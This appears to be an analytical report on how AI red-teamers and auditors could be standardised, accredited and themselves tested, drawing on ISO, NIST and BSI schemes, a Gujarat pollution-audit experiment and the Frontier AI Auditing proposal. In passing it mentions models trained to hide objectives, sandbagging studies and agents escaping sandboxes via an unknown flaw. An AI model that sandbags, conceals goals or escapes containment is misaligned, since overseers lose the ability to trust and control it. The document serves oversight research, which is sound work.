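The closest thing to an international standard for red teaming is one part of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on AI testing. That part was still a draft in 2025. A finished version could at least give customers and testers a shared description of the work to put in their contracts. Two related documents describe how to evaluate AI systems but don't cover the testers themselves. ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024) gives guidance on evaluating systems against a list of desirable qualities. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from the European standards body CEN, reviews existing methods for checking systems against requirements.

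In the United States, NIST writes drafts and guidance but doesn't license testers. In 2025 it outlined a "zero draft" on how to test and evaluate AI, an early text that it would hand over to standards bodies. After that, NIST expected to have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. The draft was to be a general framework without detailed instructions, because the methods were changing too fast. This is probably wise for a young field, but a tester could comply with such a framework and still use a judge that is wrong half the time. A 2026 report for NIST still listed methods and metrics for AI testing among the subjects that urgently needed standards.

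NIST AI 800-2 is more practical, and the International Network's guidance draws heavily on it. NIST issued it as a public draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, so it helps more with capability evaluation than with attacks.

### What a business can buy

The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each covers.

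The online shop would probably be most interested in BSI's performance test for applications built on language models. BSI tests the finished product, including the client's own instructions, data and protections, which avoids the mistake of testing only the bare model. The test can measure qualities such as correct answers, consistency with the facts, toxicity and good summaries. But Biometric Update's list of these qualities doesn't include jailbreaks or prompt injection, so an assistant could do well and still reveal the discount code to a persistent customer.

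Another scheme assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular product, using NIST's risk framework and an ISO/IEC standard. A company that passes gets a certificate and a BSI mark. A red-teaming firm could use this scheme for its attack software, so it is the closest thing here to certifying a tool. The certificate would show that the firm manages the software's risks, but not that the software finds weaknesses.

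The remaining scheme covers high-risk biometric systems that the EU's AI Act regulates, such as those that identify people remotely. Until BSI is officially designated to assess these systems, it is running the scheme as a pilot and can only help companies prepare. The testing company DEKRA is further along, since the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited it for the same kinds of system in March 2026, but it hadn't announced a designation either. The EU has postponed the relevant requirements to December 2027.

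BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. BSI sells such validation, so it has a commercial interest in that figure. The leaders might also have answered differently if the question had named a specific check. Biometric Update recommends that buyers ask what an assessment covers, which requirements it uses, who does it and what the certificate will be recognised for.

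### Who is bound, and from when?

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it demands of a tester | Who enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluators that choose to use it | No control by the company under test; disclosure of conflicts; conditions on access and transparency | Nobody outside the evaluator | Already in use |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Nobody | No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them, openness about methods and terms | Nobody | Published 18 September 2026 |
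| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers | Independence from the developer it audits | Illinois | From 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Auditors doing audits that state law requires | Enrolment in a public registry | Government Operations Agency | From January 2027 |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Private certifiers that the state designates | Meeting the state's conditions for designation | Attorney general | On designation |
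| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Being "independent" and "external" | Nobody has legal power to | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
| International Network's guidance | Nobody | Clear aims, consistent scoring, good records; red teaming excluded | Nobody | Since July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories that seek accreditation | Impartiality, competence, valid methods, evaluation of uncertainty | National accreditation bodies | While accredited |
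| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies that seek accreditation | Competence and impartiality; strict separation for Type A | National accreditation bodies | While accredited |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek certification | Nothing about the quality of its tests | Certifiers | While certified |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Nothing, unless it also certifies such systems | National accreditation bodies | While accredited |
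| ISO/IEC 42119, red-teaming part | Nobody | Nothing binding | Nobody | Still a draft in 2025 |
| NIST's drafts and guidance | Nobody | General good practice for tests | Nobody | Voluntary from publication |
| BSI's schemes | Companies that buy an assessment | Nothing, unless it submits its own product | BSI, for its own certificates | Since October 2026; biometric scheme is a pilot |

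## How could the testers themselves be tested?

Outsiders could check AI testers' work in several ways, but there is little direct evidence on which would make the testers more accurate. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

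### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. The rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years and allowed it to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

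In practice, factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

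1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

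Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73% of plants, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind. The plants also cut their pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

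Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their reports were more accurate under the new one. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of the particular firms. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus may have helped, because the auditors' pollution readings jumped when it began. Repeating the auditors' readings may have helped too, because auditors who had recently had a reading repeated were more accurate at plants under the old system, though not at plants under the new one. The researchers did not randomise either of these, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

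Gujarat reformed its system in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL.

### What carries over to AI?

The simplest lesson is that a developer shouldn't both choose and pay its tester. Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms for two cities in the first year of the experiment. The whole world has only a few dozen AI evaluators, and their skills differ widely. If three firms can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but one of them sells the developer a filter, only two are eligible. Even a random choice between two firms would weaken the link between a lenient report and the next contract. The developer would also have to accept whichever firm was drawn, so somebody would need to vet all the candidates for security in advance.

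Repeat checks may be easier in one respect for AI models than for factories. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so the colleges could never measure exactly the same smoke. A developer can save a version of a model, with its filters and settings, for a second tester to examine months later. It has to do this deliberately, because the product on sale may change within days.

The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to copy. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that the auditor was wrong. In red-teaming, a large gap could also mean that the first tester did a better job and found a jailbreak that the second tester missed. A bonus for findings that somebody else can reproduce would make more sense.

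Gujarat's auditors also knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to, while an AI tester may honestly miss a problem for lack of skill, which changing who pays would not fix. The factories probably cleaned up because the regulator acted on bad reports. It had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. More truthful reports from AI testers would have less effect if nobody could act on them.

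### Planting flaws for testers to find

The most direct way to measure testers' skill is to give them a model with known flaws. An organiser would train several versions of a model and hide a flaw in some of them. For example, one version might reveal confidential data whenever a request mentions a particular city. The organiser would keep the answers secret, give every tester the same access and time, and then count the flaws each tester found and the false alarms they raised on the clean versions.

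Researchers have tried this on a small scale. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which four teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three of them found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without it failed. The exercise therefore measured access as much as skill, so a fair comparison of testers would have to give them all the same access.

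Later in 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used ten models to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. It had only one team of testers, so it couldn't estimate how often such a team would succeed. The same people can't repeat a blind test once they know the answers, and the researchers tried several of the more promising methods only after the blind test.

Automated testers avoid this problem because a fresh copy of the software has no memory of earlier tests. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) illustrates the procedure, although it concerns small programs that predict whether patients will die or become dependent on care. The researchers fixed the judging rules before they trained any of the programs, then sealed the list of planted flaws. A language model looked for the flaws in three separate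 runs, using only queries. In every run, it found that one program had reversed the effect of age but missed that another had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. An ordinary audit script found the flaw it missed.

*AuditBench* compares automated tools on the same set of language models with various hidden behaviours. The models were trained not to reveal these behaviours when asked, because a tester could easily catch a model that did.

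The main cost would be the testers' time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that an outside audit lasting a few weeks or months costs $300,000 to $600,000. If the exercise took a similar effort, five testers would cost at least $1.5 million, not counting the flawed models. The results would also be imprecise. If a tester found 15 of 20 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be roughly 53% to 89%, so the exercise could identify a very bad tester but not rank two decent ones.

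Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and testers may try harder when they know they are being assessed. An organiser could avoid the second problem by including a flawed model among a tester's normal jobs, with a developer's help. The developer could use the scores to choose a lenient tester, so the organiser should not share them with it privately.

### Repeating a sample of the work

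A second tester can reread the first one's saved records or make new attacks on the same version of the assistant. Rereading catches mistakes in judging and takes little time. In the online shop's test, one person could reread 20% of the 1,813 replies, or about 363, in about six hours at a minute each. But only new attacks can show that the first tester's attacks were weak. Trying 20 of the shop's 100 goals, with up to 20 attempts at each, would take at most 400 attempts, or 1,200 calls to the attacker, target and judge combined.

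A sample of this size is better at deterring fraud than at measuring accuracy. If the first tester had made up the records for ten goals, the sample would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. But the first tester breached 12% of the goals, so the second should expect to breach two or three of the 20. Five breaches might suggest that the first tester had missed something, but chance alone would produce five or more about one time in twelve.

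Two honest testers may also get different results because they use different attackers or definitions of harm. Unless they agree on the rules beforehand, nobody can tell a mistake from a difference in method. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success before a test begins, as scientists often do. They also want auditors to keep records that let another auditor repeat the work.

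### Publishing how often the judge is wrong

Testers could publish the error rates of their automated judges. An outside body could check those rates by sending every tester the same set of labelled replies without the labels. If three people each labelled 1,000 short replies at a minute per reply, they would spend 50 hours in total. The set would need to be replaced regularly, because a judge that is accurate on one model's replies may do badly on the next model's.

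Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission did something similar in a joint exercise in July 2025, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two models judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers then assessed the same records. The institutes calculated a "discrepancy rate", the share of tasks on which the model and the human disagreed about whether the agent had passed.

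An overall disagreement rate is simple to publish but can be misleading. If the agent really passes 90% of the tasks, a useless judge that passes everything would disagree with the humans only 10% of the time. Missed failures and false alarms therefore need separate rates. The human reviewers were also able to see the models' verdicts, which may have nudged them towards agreement and made the judges look more accurate than they were. Hiding the verdicts until the humans had finished would take almost no extra effort.

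### Inspecting sandboxes and logs

None of the checks so far would have found the open internet connection in Irregular's test environments. An inspector could have found it by starting a test machine and trying to reach an outside address. The inspector could also run a harmless program that tries to leave the sandbox, to see whether an alarm goes off and the run stops. Another test would be to check whether the logs are complete for a random sample of old runs.

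Such an inspection would probably take days, and software could do much of it. Its main weakness is that a tester can change the settings the following week. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and propose that auditors list the conditions their conclusions depend on, and that the conclusions lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a sandbox, the safest approach would be to repeat the network checks before each job. Inspectors can also miss flaws that nobody knows about, like the one OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face. And UK AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, so an inspector there would have had to question that decision.

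### Accreditation that a tester can lose

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British technology ministry, lists quality and skills among the main challenges for the UK's market in outside AI assurance. Accreditation could address both. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for individuals, plus endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or hacking, and separate accreditation for organisations. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would help newcomers gain experience.

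The Gujarat case suggests that the threat of losing accreditation isn't enough. The regulator could withdraw auditors' certificates, yet false readings were common. It distrusted the audits so much that it mostly reviewed them as a formality. An accrediting body would therefore need to use the other checks, such as repeat tests and surprise inspections, to identify which testers should lose their accreditation.

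Withdrawing accreditation would also be awkward in such a small field. If only two organisations could test for biological risks, removing one's accreditation would leave the other with a monopoly. An accreditor might therefore prefer to suspend a tester in one specialty until it passed a new test with planted flaws.

### Have several testers examined the same model?

The international network of government institutes has published three joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and hacking, and the third, in July 2025, covered agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examined what each institute contributed, found no later published exercise.

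The July exercise mostly did not compare testers. For the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the main tests, while the other participants translated the tasks and reviewed the results in their own languages. France and South Korea also ran variations. The 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, came mainly from public datasets, and the report identifies the models only by letters. Seah and colleagues say the purpose was to learn how to test agents, not to rank the models. The exercise can show whether judging is harder in Telugu than in English, but not whether Singapore tests better than France.

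Other comparisons are mostly accidental. OpenAI and SecureBio got similar scores on what appears to be the same virology test of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says its own staff found new jailbreaks for Astra while four outside firms found none that met its criteria, but the staff had more access and computing power, so the difference doesn't prove the firms were bad at their job. No published exercise appears to have given several commercial red-teaming firms the same advanced model on equal terms and reported how much their results varied.

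Such an exercise could also help to estimate how many flaws all of them had missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for flaws:

estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) ÷ flaws found by both

If one firm found 20 flaws, another found 15, and six were the same, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50. The firms would have found 29 different flaws between them, leaving about 21 undiscovered. The formula assumes all flaws are equally easy to find, but both firms would tend to find the easy ones, so the true number of missed flaws would probably be higher. The estimate would still be much more informative than two separate lists.

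### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed plan for checking developers and their auditors. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, the non-profit that tested a Google model inside a secure enclave. Nearly 50 people contributed, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Some contributors would get work if governments adopted the plan, though not all of them endorse every part of it.

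Under the plan, auditors would check a company's safety claims and whether its practices meet relevant standards. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can be correct and still mislead people if the company uses a riskier model internally, combines safe parts in an unsafe way, or protects its public interface better than the computers where it stores its models.

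The plan's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit should give. They differ from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, although higher assurance requires more access.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system; some internal information | Differences between policy and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate deception | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
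| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the models' internals; logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything relevant, including all models and decisions as the company makes them | Tampering with the monitoring system or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
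| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, plus tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI generally and say the leading developers should reach AAL-2 soon. Both levels include red teaming, which is limited at AAL-1 and much more extensive at AAL-2. Apollo's three days with Astra would be too short even for AAL-1. Its four-month assessment of OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but it covers a narrower question, and Apollo can speak only to approved staff.

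The plan's safeguards for independence are stricter than those most testers now follow. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Audit firms would avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often cap a single client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, but according to the plan, AI may need a higher cap because there are so few leading developers. Firms would keep audits separate from consulting, and staff would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Recent employees of a developer could still help with a narrow technical question.

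An auditor's pay could never depend on the audit's result, and at AAL-3 it could not come from the audited company at all. For the lower levels, the goal was to make progress by the end of 2026 on ways to stop companies from paying their auditors directly. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for easy terms. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw a negative conclusion.

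Each report would state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could correct factual errors before publication, and its board would receive the full version. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair.

To put this into practice, Brundage and colleagues also recommend an accreditation scheme, public assessments of audit quality, legal protection for good-faith testing, and clearer rules on insurance for AI risks. Governments could require audits before buying AI for fields such as health and defence. Developers and funders would pay for research and trials to make the two highest levels possible.

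The levels are a limited check on testers because they mostly describe an audit's length, access and methods. A mediocre tester could spend two years inside OpenAI with complete access and still overlook an important flaw. Requiring a minimum score on planted flaws at each level would help, though it would make the scheme slower to start. The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the plan acknowledges.

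### A shared fund

In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose a way to pay testers without letting developers choose them. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would select and pay the testers. It would also set minimum qualifications for them, give them a protected way to report interference, and rotate those who had worked with one company for too long.

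At the costs above, $10 million would pay for about 16 to 33 audits at the lowest level, so the amount seems reasonable. It is less clear what would keep developers contributing. A developer unhappy with one assessor could no longer dismiss it, but could threaten to leave a voluntary fund, which would put pressure on every assessor the fund supports. The Gujarat experiment did not test for this problem, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. A legal duty to pay, like the fixed charge that Gujarat's factories now face, would be more dependable. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, but its members are the developers, so it shouldn't also control the list of assessors.

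A well-funded system could still test the wrong things. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. To avoid this, a system would at least need a broad enough scope and a way for affected people to influence it. CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, which even honest auditors could not have fixed.

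### Financial auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud. Andersen had also earned millions from consulting for Enron. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB sets standards, decides who may do these audits, checks how well they were done, and can fine firms or bar them from the work.

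Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve the body's standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than a government agency and, they hope, adapt faster. To stop AI companies or auditors from capturing it, many of its board members would come from outside both industries, and several governments could have a say in appointments. One way to inspect an audit would be to have another auditor repeat it with the same access.

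The American reform left the main conflict of interest in place, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but this did not become law. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. They also cite a study that compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, and their ratings differed more where the first agency probably had more business at stake. An AI oversight board that inspected reports but let developers keep choosing their testers could have the same weakness.

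A board that inspected AI testers would also have a harder job than the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules and decades of practice, whereas AI has no generally accepted criteria specific enough for an inspector to apply. If the board wrote detailed criteria now, testers might follow the checklist and miss a new kind of attack.

### Who checks the checkers?

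The chain of inspectors doesn't need to go on forever, even though a board that inspects the testers seems to need an inspector of its own, and that inspector another. In Gujarat, the chain ended with the engineering colleges. Nobody repeated their readings, but the rules kept them from auditing these particular plants, so they had no customers there to please.

Some results are also far easier to check than to produce. A tester may need thousands of attempts to find a jailbreak, but anyone with access to the same version of the model can replay it a few times and see whether it works. If the tester publishes the attack, the developer, its rivals and its critics can all try it. If they get the same result, a reader doesn't have to trust any of them completely, because they would all have to make the same mistake or tell the same lie for the result to be wrong.

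A report of no jailbreaks is harder to check, since there is nothing to replay. An organiser can instead plant flaws for the tester to find. If the organiser publishes a digital fingerprint of the list of flaws before the exercise and the list itself afterwards, anyone can confirm that the list didn't change and count how many flaws the tester found. This doesn't prove that the tester's next report of no jailbreaks is right, but it gives outsiders some idea of how much to trust it.

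Testers can't safely publish every attack, however. A working jailbreak for biological weapons should stay secret, so the public has to rely on a small group of people who have seen it. At AAL-3, the *Frontier AI Auditing* plan assumes that at least one of several auditors is honest and competent. At AAL-4, it adds separately chosen teams with nothing important in common, and attackers who try to fool the checking system. The plan acknowledges that even this can't give an absolute guarantee.

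Extra checks also become less useful as errors get rarer. Suppose testers wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time, and each further check catches half of the remaining mistakes. The first check would reduce the error rate to 10% and the second to 5%, but the fifth would only reduce it from 1.25% to about 0.6%. At some point, the money would do more good elsewhere. This calculation assumes the checks fail independently. If every checker used the same judge model, they might all miss the same attack, and a fifth check would add almost nothing.
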